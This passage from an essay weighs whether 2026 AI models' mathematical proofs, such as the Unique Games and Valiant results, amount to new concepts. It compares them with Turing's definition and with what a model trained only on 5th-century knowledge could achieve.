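The best case for a model having invented a new concept is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October along with several hundred other results. The conjecture says that certain puzzles are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She thought the paper was horribly written, but said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built by a recursive construction and unlike the two codes she would have expected. A code here is a way of writing information with so much repetition that a few spot checks reveal errors.

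Nobody had defined that code before, and the proof uses it, so the model did introduce a concept, though a modest one. Mathematicians already had the general notion of a code and knew that this sort of proof needs one. The new code is an example of that notion, roughly as the six-rule table for adding 1 is an example of a Turing machine. Moshkovitz also suspected that there may be a proof using a more natural code. She made her comments in text messages the evening the paper came out, so she may have changed her mind since.

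Zhang reports a similar assessment of the Erdős result from the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, who considers it a real conceptual advance. He says that the model introduced some new, small-scale abstractions rather than simply searching by brute force, but that it was still combining ideas from the existing literature, unlike Einstein's leap. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the mathematicians who commented on the proof for OpenAI, thought that a group of similar experts could have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent studying the model's. If so, the model's advantage was partly that it searched for a counterexample where people had not bothered to.

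Other experts describe models taking an existing method further than its inventors could. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen writes that an OpenAI proof starts where his 2016 paper stopped and gets past the limits of his strategy. A month earlier, he had tried GPT-5.5 on the same problem and made little progress. In September, Tao (2026) described how Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with significant help from AI, had extended Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's approach to fluid equations. The central idea in that case was clearly human.

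The timing of several results also suggests that the literature already contained most of what was needed to prove them. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that a certain formula takes far more additions and multiplications to calculate than a similar-looking one. According to Aaronson, both proofs seem to compress something first and then use the diagonal argument, which Turing took from Cantor. The two companies had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within weeks of each other. Similarly, in 1936 Church, Turing and Post reached equivalent definitions of computability because they had all read much the same mathematics. The models may also approach problems in similar ways, since their developers train them on similar text by similar methods.

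Turing's definition was also nearly ready in the literature, but only for a reader in the 1930s. Besides helping to prove a result, it let mathematicians ask of any problem whether a machine can decide it and, later, how long the machine would need. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns the second question. None of the assessments of the 2026 proofs describes a definition that led to new questions in this way, but such an effect can take years to appear, and most of these proofs are only weeks old.

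### What a 5th-century model would lack

A long search is the easiest advantage to give a 5th-century model. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours for its result on fluid flow. If every agent ran the whole time, that is 880,000 hours, or about a century of work for one agent. Testers could let a 5th-century model search for just as long without giving it any knowledge of later history. But the model would still have to take a correct step now and then, and too little ancient text probably survives to train a model that can do so with present methods.

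A way to check the model's work is harder to supply. Reliable checks along the way greatly reduce the computation a long search needs, and Lean provides them for modern proofs. But Lean is a computer program built on formal logic, so a model that could read its language and error messages would be learning from the century of mathematics it was supposed to do without. Testers could hide the program and tell the model only whether each step was valid, or have people check its steps against Euclid's postulates. Either method would work for geometry and arithmetic, but not for judging whether a proposed definition of "procedure" was a good one. The lack of a clear verdict may also partly explain why models that can prove famous theorems still did badly when Epoch asked them to invent a training method.

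A 5th-century model would have to rediscover modern mathematics before it could use it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis builds on centuries of theorems, and the model could not begin it without them. Turing's definition depends less on later mathematics than his undecidability proof, which needs a form of the diagonal argument, so a strong 5th-century model might manage the definition but not the proof. 2026 models succeed with diagonal arguments, but their corpus is full of examples, so their success is little evidence of whether a 5th-century model could invent one.

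The remaining difference is that people had already posed these questions, in 1859, 1946 and 1999. The models did have to pose smaller questions themselves, because they had to think of the intermediate statements that make up a long proof. That is a real ability, but each statement only had to help with a goal that was already fixed. The 2026 results correspond at best to level 2 of the protocol for the Turing machine test, where the prompt supplies the main question.

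Ancient books also contain unsettled questions, and some of them would make a fairer comparison with the results of 2026. In about AD 100, Nicomachus of Gerasa wrote about perfect numbers, which equal the sum of their smaller divisors (6 = 1 + 2 + 3). He knew of four, 6, 28, 496 and 8,128, and stated that perfect numbers end alternately in 6 and 8. Euclid's rule for producing perfect numbers gives 33,550,336 and 8,589,869,056 as the next two, and both end in 6. Confirming the second requires showing that 131,071 is prime, which takes 72 divisions. A 5th-century model could refute Nicomachus with methods in its corpus, and its readers could check the answer with counting rods.
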